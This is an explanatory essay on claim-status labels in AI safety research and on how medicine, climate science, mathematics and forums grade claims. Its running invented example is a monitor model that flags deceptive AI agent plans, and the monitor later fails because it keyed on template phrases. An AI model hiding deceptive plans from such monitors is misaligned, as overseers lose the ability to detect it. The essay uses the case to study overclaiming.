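# Claim-status labels in AI safety research, and whether labelling unproven results reduces overclaiming

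## What do the labels "active", "scaffold", "conjecture" and "retracted" mean?

A claim-status label is a short public note in which a research programme states whether it asserts one of its claims, assumes it for now, has yet to test it, or has withdrawn it. Such labels matter in AI safety research, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, because other people act on the results. For example, a company may release a model partly because a paper reports that some safeguard works. If the paper states the result more strongly than the evidence allows, the company has less reason to release the model than it thinks. Labels are one proposed remedy, in the hope that readers who can tell a tested result from a working assumption will treat the two differently.

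No published standard defines "active", "scaffold", "conjecture" and "retracted" together, and no programme appears to use exactly these four, so the definitions below are working ones. The nearest full scheme is in *Toward a Compositional Knowledge Architecture for a Shared Organizational Cortex* (Miracle, Georgiou and colleagues, 2026), which sets out a design for a shared store of an organisation's judgements. Every claim in the store has one of five standings (proposed, accepted, contested, retracted or superseded), and fixed rules govern how a claim moves from one standing to another.

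### Working definitions

- *Active*: a claim the programme now asserts and defends on evidence it names. A reader can rely on it, within the limits it states.
- *Scaffold*: an assumption or framework the programme keeps because other work depends on it, without asserting it as established. A reader can build on it provisionally.
- *Conjecture*: a precise statement that the programme puts forward without a proof or an adequate test. A reader who cares about it should test it.
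- *Retracted*: a claim the programme once asserted and has now withdrawn, and which it keeps on the record with the reason. A reader should stop using it and look again at whatever rested on it.

Some programmes already give readers this kind of advice. *Claims*, a page from the US Department of Energy's systems-biology platform KBase, suggests that users treat a claim as a stable premise unless it has low confidence or many caveats, in which case they should use it as a starting point for a hypothesis.

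Researchers can rely on an active claim without knowing that it is true. Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, describes evidence as giving an author the right to assert a claim, and notes that this right is separate from the claim's truth. A true claim may still lack the evidence needed to assert it, and a well-supported claim may have to be withdrawn when better evidence arrives. The label "active" should guarantee that somebody checked the claim against its evidence before labelling it. Under *ResearchLoop* (2026), a set of controls for AI-assisted research, authors may assert a claim only when the type of evidence, its origin, its scope and its audit status all match the kind of claim. Otherwise the statement stays a hypothesis, a plan or a limitation. *AutoResearch* (2026) applies a similar check to whole sentences, so a sentence that joins a tested result to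 a guess fails.

Scaffolds are legitimate, and a research programme probably couldn't do without them, but they cause trouble when people forget which parts are scaffolding. *Science's Scaffolding and the Second Philosopher* (2021) recounts an 1899 address in which the physicist J. H. Poynting warned that giving hypotheses the same validity as facts was "to confuse the temporary scaffolding with the building itself". Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, proposes publishing a paper's argument as a graph, with claims, evidence and assumptions as separate nodes. The prototype warns an author who marks a claim "supported" when nothing in the graph supports it. Ma considers such a claim structurally an assumption, whatever its author calls it. Miracle and colleagues require their system to search for evidence behind each assumption. If it finds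 none, anyone who later presents the claim must show the assumption beside it.

A conjecture has to be precise because a vague one can't be tested. In *Rebuilding a Field's Open-Problem Catalog from the Literature* (2026), software read papers and judged whether each advanced, solved or refuted an open problem in AI or databases. A hand check of all 41 verdicts of "solves" or "refutes" found nine correct, thirty partly correct and two wrong. Most catalogue entries posed a question, which can't be refuted. Five of the eight correct refutations in AI concerned the minority of entries that named a claim.

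*How a Prediction Dies* (Lei and Lei, 2026) describes how one claim became that precise. The claim was registered on AITRAP, a platform where language-model agents make claims about their own network and challenge one another's. It predicted that most links between problem areas would stay attached to a single line of exploration. The first version could not be tested because it defined neither a link nor membership of the line. Over four versions, revised in response to three challenges, the claim gained definitions, a 50% threshold, a minimum of 20 links and a deadline. In the data, 9 of 79 links (11.4%) fitted the prediction, and its author declared the claim refuted.

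The platform then had no status for the result, because its list did not include "refuted" and the server rejected the word. Lei and Lei point out that such a system makes it easier to claim a result than to retract it. The four labels defined above have a similar but smaller gap. A conjecture that fails its test was never asserted, so "retracted" fits it badly, and a programme limited to these four labels would have to write "refuted" in the accompanying note.

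Retraction also means keeping the old claim visible. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of lessons from training language models, recommends tagging a retracted claim rather than silently editing it. The book had reported, from a single training run, that a compressed number format matched the quality of a larger one. Better measurement contradicted this, and the claim stayed in the text with a retraction note. The same audit upheld another claim and strengthened a third. The reasoning is that readers can trust the remaining claims only if they can see that those claims were checked and held up. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) applies the same practice to a log, which keeps the old claim and adds a new record of the contradiction.

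A useful retraction names its target. A grading rule in *Features as Rewards* (2026) counts a retraction as substantive only if it identifies exactly which part of a claim it withdraws, and the grader ignores whether the original claim was correct. That seems right, since people withdraw claims for losing their support as well as for being false. (Even the target can go astray. Tesseract Academy's *Science has no Shepard's* (2026) reports that one public register systematically lists retraction notices as retracted research.)

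### What a status leaves out

A status label records how a programme publicly treats a claim, which is separate from how sure the author is of it. A mathematician may be nearly certain of a conjecture, but it stays a conjecture until someone proves it. A team that asserts a modest claim on modest evidence can legitimately label it active. Even labels that do express confidence need careful reading. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) sort the sources in *EvalSafetyGap*, their review of 373 studies on the evaluation and safety of language models, into high, moderate and low confidence. They warn that these ratings are meant to help readers compare sources and should not be read as grades of certainty.

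The type of evidence doesn't determine a claim's status either, because the same evidence can be good for one claim and poor for another. Ulurmak and Kurban distinguish what a source measures, what its authors infer, and what the review uses it to support. For instance, a developer's safety report may be authoritative about the developer's declared testing procedure but offer no independent evidence that its model is safer than a rival's. "Evidence: developer's report" could therefore accompany either an active claim or a conjecture.

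A claim's importance is probably the most tempting thing to confuse with its status, because researchers most want to call settled the claims their programme depends on. Ma separates validity (whether the evidence supports the claim) from significance (whether the claim matters). The Reflective-Ethical Engine (REE), a project to design an AI architecture, shows how the two can be confused. *REE Architectural Invariants* lists commitments such as the absence of any explicit ethics module, describes them as axiomatic, and warns that changing one would invalidate large parts of the project. The page gives their status as "stable", but under the definitions above they are important scaffolds.

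The word "active" can also suggest that someone is working on the claim. Stratoatlas' *What Research contains*, a page from a small research project, lists "active lines", each with a question and a stake. A question asserts nothing, so "active" here means that work on it continues. Status on that page reflects how far a question has been worked, not how important it is. For the US standards body NISO, an active standard is one in effect, and according to NISO's note, the status doesn't indicate whether the standard is valid. In the sense defined above, the label doesn't depend on whether anyone is working on the claim, so a claim can stay active for years after its last author moved on, and a claim can be retracted while a team is still trying to find out what went wrong.

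The AGI Company's *Dimension registry* requires a page to show both statuses every time, because a measure can be in current use and still await validation. If the page prints "current" and leaves out "provisional", readers mistake a definition in use for a validated measurement. A simpler fix for a claim list would be to replace "active" with "asserted".

"Scaffold" is also ambiguous. To a programmer it suggests an unfinished skeleton that someone will fill in later. An unfinished proof needs more work from its author, whereas an assumption may be complete and carefully worded but still lack evidence. AI researchers also use "scaffold" for the software that gives a model tools and instructions, as Ulurmak and Kurban do when they discuss test conditions. If a safety paper labels a claim "scaffold" without explanation, readers may take it to mean unfinished work, an assumption or this kind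 of software.

### Overclaiming

Overclaiming means asserting a claim more strongly, more broadly or with more certainty than its evidence supports. Li offers a compact way to locate the excess, by writing a claim as

Claim(h, s, b, m)

where h is the hypothesis, s the strength of the assertion, b the boundary within which it holds, and m its modal status, such as possible, supported, demonstrated or discovered. Li's glossary lists "possible", "supported" and "demonstrated" under both strength and modal status, so the notation needs a sharper division before anyone can apply it. A workable one takes strength as how much the claim says happens, and modal status as how firmly the author says it is known.

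In an invented example, a second AI model, called a monitor, reads an AI agent's plan before the agent acts and flags plans that hide their real purpose. An outside team tests the monitor on coding tasks with one agent model, using 200 deceptive plans and 1,000 honest ones. The monitor flags 176 of the deceptive plans (88%) and 31 of the honest ones (3.1%).

A writer can overclaim in three ways while keeping the same hypothesis. "The monitor catches virtually every deceptive plan in the test" overstates the strength of the result, since 24 plans got through. "The monitor catches 88% of deceptive plans" overstates the scope. It omits that the test covered only coding tasks and one agent model, and that people wrote the plans, which may look quite different from plans an agent forms by itself. "Researchers have established that the monitor flags 88% of such plans on coding tasks" gets the number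 and the setting right but overstates the certainty, because one unreplicated test does not establish much.

Safety claims seem most vulnerable at the limits of where they apply. Safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use, address this by making their claims conditional. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) treats an outright claim that a system is "acceptably safe" for some purpose only as a placeholder for more specific claims beneath it. Another kind of claim compares the system with its predecessor on named benchmarks.

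Real claims often go wrong in two parts at once. In one of Li's examples, Google's AI system Co-Scientist proposed drug candidates for acute myeloid leukaemia, some of which showed anti-tumour activity in laboratory cell lines. Saying that it "discovered new treatments" extends the claim's boundary from cells to patients and raises its modal status from supported to discovered.

Li also puts the excess into a formula. Let Req(C) be the evidence that claim C requires and Sup(E, C) the support that the available evidence E provides. With a scoring rule ℓ that a field chooses for itself, the shortfall is an "epistemic debt":

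Debt = max{0, ℓ(Req(C)) − ℓ(Sup(E, C))}

An author can clear the debt by gathering more evidence, or by weakening the claim, narrowing its boundary, lowering its modal status or revising the hypothesis. Li provides a ladder that could serve as a rough score, from L0 (an AI system proposed the idea) through L3 (independent data or an independent experiment supports it) to L6 (the finding can support practical use). The monitor test reaches L3 at best, and the claim "This monitor makes the agent safe to release" needs L6, so the debt is at least three rungs. This subtraction is crude because the rungs may not be evenly spaced, and Li presents the score as a diagnostic, not a universal measure of evidence.

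A one-word status mostly corrects m. An author can still label a claim "conjecture" when its boundary is far too wide, or "active" after turning 88% into "virtually every". Li also points out that a sentence may stay within the evidence while the title, abstract or press release implies something much bigger. A status label on the sentence doesn't correct that implication.

### One claim through four statuses

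The claim "this monitor catches deceptive plans" might start as a scaffold. Suppose a team designing a procedure for releasing AI agents assumes that the monitor works, and on that basis decides how many people will review flagged plans and who may override a flag. Nothing yet shows that the assumption is true. The label is justified because the design needs some assumption about the monitor, and because the team has listed the parts of the procedure that would fail if this one were false.

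The claim becomes a conjecture when the team rewrites it so that a test could refute it. The team now predicts that, on coding tasks with the named agent model, the monitor will flag at least 80% of deceptive plans and at most 5% of honest ones. This step adds no evidence for the claim, but it does require a test rule that accounts for uncertainty. The AITRAP claim lacked such a rule, and Lei and Lei count it as a weakness that the criterion compared a bare percentage with the threshold. The team therefore requires the whole 95% interval to meet each limit. Strictly, the rewording creates a new claim. Miracle and colleagues treat a claim's wording as fixed, so any revision becomes a separate claim that supersedes the old one.

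The outside team then runs its test and finds a detection rate of 88% (95% interval roughly 83% to 92%) and a false-alarm rate of 3.1% (95% interval roughly 2% to 4%). Both clear their limits, so the claim becomes active, but only for coding tasks with that agent model.

Some months later, a researcher notices that the outside team produced all 200 deceptive plans from one template, and that the monitor was picking up the template's stock phrases. On 200 rewritten plans, the monitor flags 62, or 31%. The team retracts the claim about detection and says why. The false-alarm figure stands, because the honest plans never used the template. Discovering the template would have justified a retraction even without the second test, since it removed the support for the claim. Under Miracle and colleagues' rule, a claim loses its standing when no justification for it remains supported, whether or not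 anyone has shown it to be false. The release procedure assumed a working monitor, so it now needs review. If the makers build a better monitor, the claim about the new monitor starts again as a conjecture.

### Four links between a label and less overclaiming

"Labelling reduces overclaiming" sounds like one hypothesis, but it needs four things to happen:

1. The author, having to choose a status, writes the claim less strongly.
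2. The reader notices the label.
3. The reader's belief moves by the right amount.
4. The label survives when other people repeat the claim.

Strictly speaking, overclaiming occurs only in the author's wording and in later repetition. What readers notice and believe affects how much damage an overclaim does. A labelling scheme could therefore make authors more careful even if no reader looked at the labels. It could also inform attentive readers without changing how boldly authors write.

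The losses at each step multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that half of readers notice a label, half of those adjust their belief correctly, and half of retellings keep the label. The label would then work for a quarter of the people who read the original and an eighth of those who hear the claim second-hand. Miracle and colleagues use the established term "uncertainty absorption" for the loss in retelling, where people pass on a conclusion without the evidence and doubts that others need to judge whether it still holds.

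The designers of these schemes have mostly not tested the four links, and several acknowledge this. *ResearchLoop* presents its rule as a method for admitting claims and does not assert that the method improves research. Ma calls the expected saving in readers' effort a hypothesis. Miracle and colleagues ran a registered experiment, but it measured how well their system retrieves material, not what people believe after reading that material.

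If 30% of the claims that a programme labels "conjecture" later turn out to be true, the right amount of belief in such a claim is about 30% for a reader who knows nothing else about it. Less belief isn't automatically better, because the goal is discernment, which means believing well-supported claims more than poorly supported ones.

Before a programme introduces labels, readers might give well-supported claims an average probability of 80% and poorly supported ones 40%. If the figures then fall to 60% and 20%, readers have become more sceptical but no better at telling the two groups apart, because the gap is still 40 points. In AI safety that scepticism can do harm, since the well-supported claims readers now doubt more may include warnings about real dangers. If the figures had instead moved to 80% and 20%, the gap would have grown to 60 points and the labels would have helped readers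 tell the groups apart. An experiment that covered only the poorly supported claims would find the same drop, from 40% to 20%, in both cases.

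## How do other fields grade their claims?

Several fields had ways to show readers how far to trust a claim long before anyone proposed the four labels. The schemes used in mathematics, climate science, medicine and rationalist forums differ mainly in who assigns a grade and how much evidence it requires.

### Mathematics

Mathematicians use the simplest scheme. A theorem is a statement with an accepted proof, and a conjecture is a precise statement that nobody has proved or refuted. There is no grade between them, however much evidence supports a conjecture. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a large collection of mathematical problems, gives the example of Hadamard matrices. These are square grids of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Mathematicians conjecture that one exists for every size that is a multiple of four. They have found one for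 each of the first 166 such sizes but not for the next, 668, so the statement is still a conjecture.

Traditionally, referees and other readers decide whether a proof is good enough. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, a core program (the kernel) checks every step instead. An author who has no proof yet can write the word "sorry" where the proof should go. Lean then accepts the statement with a warning, and the author can use it in other proofs. Lean treats "sorry" as an extra axiom and can list the axioms behind any theorem, so nobody has to remember which later results depend on the unproved statement. None of the other schemes has anything as close to a temporary stand-in for a missing proof.

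The collection in *Formal Conjectures*, which first appeared in May 2025, consists of problems written in Lean. It has since grown to 7,559 statements, each with one of five tags:

- *research open*: a research problem that nobody is known to have solved (1,642 statements)
- *research solved*: a research problem with a known solution (2,923)
- *textbook*: a result at high-school to graduate level (242)
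- *API*: a basic fact about a new definition, for general reuse (608)
- *test*: a sanity check (2,144)

Only the tags "open" and "solved" indicate where research stands. "Solved" means that a proof exists somewhere, perhaps only in ordinary prose, so the tag doesn't imply that a computer has checked it. The collection holds or links to a computer-checked proof for 1,234 of the solved problems, or 42%.

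Contributors propose the tags, and human reviewers who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics check each contribution. When someone settles an open problem, the maintainers retag it as solved. A refutation counts as a solution, and for a yes-or-no question the entry then states the negation. Contributors fix the wording in advance, so people can check a newly announced result against it. After someone announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, a Lean proof confirmed that the counterexample refuted the statement already in the collection.

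Tags can still be wrong. The maintainers have since retagged 17 of a fixed set of 100 open problems as solved. Three of those had solutions in the literature already, so their "open" tags were probably wrong from the start. A more common fault is a Lean statement that differs from the one mathematicians meant. Contributors have fixed 291 of these, and an audit of 100 solved and supporting statements found 14 more. Lean's kernel can't catch such errors, because it checks a proof only against the statement as written. AI safety researchers face a similar problem when a model passes a test that measures something slightly different from the claim.

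In *Proposal*, Kitamura (January 2026) suggested finer labels for this collection that would separate original conjectures from major milestones and from the best known partial results. Another contributor, Franz Huschenbeth, replied that the project exists to supply open problems for testing AI systems and that tracking their status is "a small byproduct". The project kept its distinction between open and solved. That is reasonable for a benchmark, whose users mostly need to know whether a problem is still open, but readers of a research programme usually need to know more.

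### Climate science

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, must report on questions that nobody can settle by proof. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gives IPCC authors two scales for grading their claims.

The confidence scale grades how well founded a finding is. A team of authors rates the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. It then combines the two into one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. The likelihood scale grades how probable an outcome is, when the team can put a number on it:

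| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Most of these ranges overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely", and a "likely" outcome could have a probability of 67% or 99%.

A coin toss shows why the panel needs both scales. Anyone can have very high confidence that a fair coin is about as likely as not to land heads. Someone who knows nothing about a coin might also say "about as likely as not", but Mastrandrea and colleagues rule out using the term to express ignorance. They generally reserve likelihood terms for findings that deserve high or very high confidence. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors should say so and assign no confidence level. If the support for a finding is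 overwhelming, they may state it as fact.

Authors grade their own findings, although most of the evidence comes from other people's studies. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and suggest that each member write down a private assessment before the discussion. Authors must also publish a "traceable account" of how they weighed the evidence. However, the guidance has no formula for turning evidence and agreement into a confidence level, and it explicitly lets authors assign different levels to the same combination of the two.

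That freedom can lead to inconsistent grading. Janzwood, in *Confident, likely, or both?*, notes criticism that authors applied the language unevenly in the panel's fifth report, and that the differences between its scales remained unclear. The panel still used the 2010 approach in its sixth report (IPCC, *Box 1.1, Figure 1*). The next report's authors can change a grade when they reassess the evidence, though Mastrandrea and colleagues caution that people stay anchored to earlier estimates. Outside experts can also object before publication. The IPCC (2026) opened the draft of its next report on physical science to them from August to October 2026, in the first of several rounds of review.

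### Medicine

Medical reviewers use a more explicit procedure called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which has four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. A grade applies to all the evidence about one outcome of a treatment, so one treatment can have several grades (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024, *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*).

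In one example, reviewers looked at nine trials of compression stockings on long flights and graded the evidence for each outcome separately. A single grade for "compression stockings work" would have hidden the differences between outcomes. There was high-certainty evidence that stockings reduce symptomless clots in deep veins by about 90%. For clots near the skin, the certainty was only moderate, because the results were also compatible with no effect or a small increase. For swelling, it was low, because the trials used an unvalidated measure and did not blind the assessment.

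The study design sets the starting level. Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 2*, start randomised trials at high and non-randomised studies at low. Reviewers can then lower the grade for any of five reasons:

- *Risk of bias*: the studies have flaws in their design or conduct.
- *Inconsistency*: their results differ for no clear reason.
- *Indirectness*: the patients, treatments or outcomes differ from those in the question.
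- *Imprecision*: the range of plausible effects is too wide.
- *Publication bias*: unfavourable results are probably missing.

The GRADE handbook also gives three reasons to raise a grade: a large effect, an effect that grows with the dose, and remaining sources of error that would make the effect look smaller than it is. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 4*, advise reviewers to suspect publication bias when the evidence consists of small, industry-funded studies. Anyone grading AI safety evidence might want a similar warning about tests that developers run on their own models.

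Each serious concern lowers the certainty rating by one level, and each very serious concern lowers it by two. A review of knee-ligament surgery, *Quadriceps, hamstring and patella tendon autografts for primary anterior cruciate ligament reconstruction*, gives the example of high-certainty evidence that falls to low after two serious concerns. People following the procedure can still disagree, even about the starting rating. NHMRC's *Assessing certainty of evidence*, an official Australian guide, starts non-randomised trials at high and only observational studies at low.

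The rule for imprecision is especially useful because it ties the grade to the exact claim. In an example from Guyatt and colleagues, trials of corticosteroids for pneumonia found 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with a 95% interval from 6 to 52 fewer. If reviewers claim only that the drugs reduce deaths, the whole interval supports the claim and the grade can stay high. If they claim a reduction of at least 10 deaths per 1,000, part of the interval falls short and the grade drops, for example from high to moderate. A claim of at least 5 fewer deaths per 1,000 would not lower the grade, because the whole interval is above 5.

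Cochrane, whose handbook contains the stockings example, prefers that two people grade the evidence independently and then agree on any downgrades, and it requires a written justification. The grade also determines the wording of the conclusion. According to *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs*, a treatment "reduces" a risk at high certainty, "probably reduces" it at moderate certainty and "may reduce" it at low certainty. At very low certainty, reviewers call the effect "very uncertain". Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues (2025) advise that panels should generally make strong recommendations only when certainty is high or moderate.

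### Rationalist forums

Rationalist forums are online communities, such as LessWrong, whose members write about reasoning and often about the risks of AI. Status notes on these forums started partly to handle changes of mind. As *Epistemic State* explains, muflax (2011) wanted to keep old texts online but worried that "someone might think I still endorsed them". muflax therefore marked each text to show whether its author still believed it fully, partly or not at all.

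In *About This Website*, the essayist Gwern acknowledges borrowing the idea and replacing most of the markers with eight levels of probability: "certain", "highly likely", "likely", "possible", "unlikely", "highly unlikely", "remote" and "impossible". Each tag covers a whole essay and gives Gwern's own sense of how well supported it is or how likely its main ideas are to be right. Separate tags give the essay's state of completion and the importance of its topic, so an essay can be labelled finished and important but also "unlikely".

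The blogger Scott Alexander turned the tag into free text. *Epistemic Disclosure*, a short account of the practice, lists examples such as "very speculative" and "more crackpottish than usual". Other writers copied the format, and some used it mainly for jokes.

*Epistemic Effort*, a LessWrong post, proposed that authors report what they had done to check an idea instead of how confident they felt. The suggested steps range from idle musing, through five minutes of serious, timed thought, to a literature review or a randomised trial. One commenter liked this because people attach very different probabilities to words like "likely", whereas a description of the work is harder to misread. Another objected that five minutes' thought from an expert economist could be worth more than five hours from an undergraduate. A third pointed out that someone can put enormous effort into an idea without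 testing it. These objections seem worth weighing against the proposal's strength, which is that a reader can at least ask for evidence that the work was done.

By 2018 the main dispute was whether authors should describe their epistemic status in free text or choose from a fixed list. Raemon (2018), in *[Feature Idea] Epistemic Status*, proposed that LessWrong offer authors a short menu ("exploratory", "my best guess" or "authoritative") with room for an optional comment. A user called quanticle had come to ignore most free-text notes as displays of wit, and argued that standard categories would let readers compare and filter posts. Vladimir Nesov thought a menu would feel like a multiple-choice test in which every answer is slightly wrong. Said Achmiz replied to another defender of free text that such notes make sense only to people who share the author's culture.

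Raemon had in mind a separate feature for explicit probabilities, in which authors would attach numbers to individual claims and other users could add their own. This looks like the best answer to the dispute, because a post usually contains many claims and it isn't clear what a single 70% probability for all of them would mean. Another user asked whether anyone had tried the proposed menu on a sample of existing posts. Nobody had, and Raemon agreed it was a good idea. Trying the four labels on existing posts would be an easy first test of them too.

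Even a sincere note can have mixed effects. *Epistemic statuses are lazy, and that is a good thing* (2018) describes adopting the notes as "a hack" for publishing half-baked ideas, after an essay on Singapore had sat unpublished for years. The notes are also separate from the text they qualify. Gwern's current *Style guide* calls for unhedged prose, so a sentence quoted without the essay's tag reads as a flat assertion. In a GRADE review, hedges such as "probably" are part of the sentence, so they remain when it is quoted.

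### Authors and assessors

| Scheme | What it grades | Levels | Who assigns the grade | What changes it | Level for withdrawal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tags for Lean problems | One formal statement | 5, of which 2 give research status | Contributors and reviewers | A proof, a refutation or the discovery of an older solution | No |
| IPCC confidence | One finding | 5 | The author team | A new judgement of evidence and agreement | No |
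| IPCC likelihood | One outcome | 7 | The author team | A new estimate of probability | No |
| GRADE | All evidence on one outcome | 4 | Reviewers, ideally two | Five reasons to lower, three to raise | No |
| Epistemic state markers | One text | 3 levels of belief | The author | A change of mind | Nearly: "not believed" |
| Gwern's tags | One essay | 8 | The author | A change of mind | No |
| Epistemic effort notes | One post | No fixed number | The author | More checking | No |
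| The four labels | One claim | 4 | The programme | The programme's decision | Yes |

Authors who grade their own work can tell readers things that only they know, such as that they wrote an essay in an afternoon or stopped believing it years ago. But an overconfident author will probably choose an overconfident tag, because the same judgement produces the claim and the tag. Outside assessors address that problem, and they can also resist an author's interest in a favourable grade.

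In the invented example of a monitor for deceptive AI plans, the team sincerely labelled its claim "active" before anyone noticed that the test plans shared a template. An assessor working through GRADE's five reasons would have had to ask, under indirectness, whether those plans resembled the ones that AI agents form by themselves. That question might have exposed the template months earlier. Honest labelling couldn't have exposed it, because the team didn't know about it.

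Most of the schemes have no level for withdrawal because a new grade replaces the old one. The IPCC's earlier findings stay in its earlier reports, and the maintainers of the Lean collection never correct a frozen version, so fixes appear only in the next one. This preserves the record, but the old version carries no warning for someone who finds it. The "retracted" label improves on this by putting the warning on the old claim itself.

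### What the four labels lack

The word "conjecture" comes from mathematics, and a scaffold works much like a statement with "sorry" in place of its proof. In use, though, the four labels most resemble muflax's markers, since both show where authors stand on their own claims and let them disown a claim without deleting it. The labels differ from mathematics in the most important step, which is promoting a conjecture. A mathematical conjecture becomes a theorem only when someone proves it, whereas a programme's researchers can move a conjecture to "active" whenever they consider the evidence good enough.

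The main gap is therefore that the definition of an active claim requires named evidence but sets no minimum standard for it. A result from one unreplicated test would be labelled active, and so would a result that twenty teams have confirmed, though the two would usually get different GRADE ratings. The IPCC's confidence scale has a milder form of this weakness, so the complaints about its inconsistent use are unsurprising. The four labels would probably do worse, because everything a programme asserts gets the same label.

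A programme could fix much of this by publishing a minimum for "active". It might require at least independent support (L3 on Li's ladder of evidence). For numerical claims, it could adopt the monitor team's rule that the whole 95% interval must clear a stated limit, which is similar to how GRADE treats imprecision. The monitor's detection rate passed with a limit of 80% but would have failed with one of 85%, so the programme would have to set the limit before seeing the result. Otherwise, it could choose a limit to get the label it wanted.

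Independent grading would be harder to copy, because a small safety team can't easily find two outside reviewers for every claim. The team could use outside reviewers only for claims that affect whether a model is released. GRADE's link between certainty and strong recommendations also suggests a rule that nobody may justify a release with a claim still labelled a scaffold or a conjecture.

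## How do AI research programmes record the status of claims?

AI researchers have no shared grading scheme as widely used as GRADE, so programmes that record the status of their claims have mostly devised their own. Some put a short table or scope statement in a paper. Others keep a claim ledger, which lists each claim with an identifier, its evidence, its status and sometimes the claims it depends on. A few have written software that changes a claim's status when its evidence fails.

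### Status inside a paper

Ulurmak and Kurban include a status table in their review of how people evaluate language models. They suggest that benchmark scores and training rewards can fail in a similar way, when the measured number rises while the quality it stands for does not. The table gives a status to five parts of this framework:

- *Instability decomposition*, a list of six factors that might widen the gap between a score and its target: working hypothesis
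- *Evaluation-side extension*, the idea that choosing models by a benchmark can raise scores faster than ability: testable analogy
- *Alignment Trilemma*, three goals that a training method should meet: engineering taxonomy
- *Expectation 1*, that capability and safety scores vary differently across models: exploratory, currently indeterminate
- *Expectation 4*, that the gap between open and closed models differs across capability, safe behaviour and disclosure: exploratory empirical pattern

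The entry for the trilemma is probably the most useful, because the name suggests a theorem that no method can meet all three goals at once, and the table explicitly rules out that reading.

However, these statuses don't form a scale, so a reader can't use the table to rank the five items by how well supported they are. "Currently indeterminate" describes the state of the evidence, while "engineering taxonomy" describes the kind of item. A taxonomy can be more or less useful, but no experiment could make it an established result.

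The table is also far from the abstract, where Ulurmak and Kurban write that their framework "unifies" two fields and that the decomposition and trilemma formalise it. In the section containing the table, they introduce the same framework as "not a formal unification", so people who read only the abstract see the stronger claim without the qualification.

The review also separates four levels of evidence: a symptom, such as judges who disagree about a model; an association between that symptom and repeated selection of models; an experiment that changes the selection or training; and an explanation of the mechanism that survives rival tests. Under its rule, only the last two justify causal language. Ulurmak and Kurban place their own comparison of ten models mostly at the levels of symptom and association, so by this rule they may not write that optimisation caused the differences they found.

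Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, mark their limits in prose, under the headings "What the paper establishes" and "What the paper does not establish". They propose an AI system that only makes predictions, and whose training never rewards it for the effects of those predictions. Their main safety result is a bound:

Probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

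All possible predictors are grouped by how well they do on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training favours some over others, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. With invented numbers, if R is one in a million and C is ten, the probability is at most one in 100,000. If C is a million, the bound is 1, which rules nothing out.

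Bengio and colleagues prove the inequality under a stated condition on training, but they only argue that C and R are small. Under the four labels, the inequality would be "active". The claim that C and R are small would be a "conjecture" once someone had stated it precisely enough to test. The component that sorts raw text into facts and mere assertions would be a "scaffold", because the paper describes what it must do but gives no algorithm.

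The paper's list of things not established covers harm from honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, queries designed to trick the system, agents built on top of the predictor, and several predictors interacting. The bound also measures danger by what an ideal reasoner would believe given the training data, so it offers no protection against hazards that the data don't reveal. Such a list seems more helpful than a one-word status because it names specific wrong conclusions a hurried reader might draw, such as that any agent built on the predictor is safe. The abstract also includes the main condition, since the sentence announcing the proof begins "We prove that, under assumptions".

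A table or scope statement in a published paper shows the status of claims when the paper was finished, whereas a ledger is meant to change. If somebody later finds that training can enormously increase the share of dangerous predictors, the passage in the paper stays as it is.

### A claim ledger, step by step

*ResearchLoop* describes a ledger kept as a text file in a version-control system, which stores every earlier version and who changed it. Each entry has these fields:

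- an identifier
- the research question the claim helps to answer
- the class of claim (for example design, process, audit or empirical)
- the statement itself
- the evidence it requires, and the identifier of the "gate" that checks for that evidence
- a status, such as planned, admitted, blocked, contradicted or forbidden
- the scope within which the paper may state it
- an audit note

The developers used the ledger on their own work, and one of their entries was the claim that ResearchLoop reduces unsupported claims in AI-written reports. An entry of this kind goes through six steps:

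1. A researcher writes the statement and links it to a research question.
2. The researcher assigns a class, which determines the evidence needed. An empirical claim needs controlled runs, a fixed baseline, measures chosen in advance and an audit. A design claim, such as "the protocol records a fingerprint of each file", needs only a specification and a ledger entry.
3. A person writes the gate, or takes it from a protocol. It lists the files that must exist, where they must be and how the software should check them.
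4. An AI agent, a script or a person does the work and saves the results. Whoever does the work cannot promote the claim.
5. The software runs the gate. The claim becomes admitted if the gate passes and contradicted if the evidence conflicts with it. Otherwise it is blocked or stays a draft, with a note of what is missing.
6. The paper may state the claim as a result only if it is admitted, and only within its recorded scope.

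The gate for this claim failed throughout the project's first three versions, so the developers could not assert it. They accepted it after a controlled study, but only as a claim about the verdicts of an automatic audit, because no human judges had checked the reports. According to the entry, a larger replication that found no significant difference would overturn the claim.

Assigning a class may be the most valuable step, because it catches a common kind of overclaiming. A team that has built a system to record file fingerprints can easily end up writing that the system improves reproducibility. In the ledger, that the system records fingerprints is a design claim and that it improves reproducibility is an empirical one, and the specification that supports the design claim is not enough to permit the empirical one. The "forbidden" category also guards against overclaiming, by listing descriptions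 that the paper may not use. For a test on public coding problems, these include "leaderboard result" and "general code-generation improvement".

The gates are fairly crude. In the example gate that *ResearchLoop* prints for the claim about unsupported claims, every check tests only whether a file exists. A file showing no effect would pass as easily as one showing a large effect, so a person still has to judge whether the evidence supports the claim.

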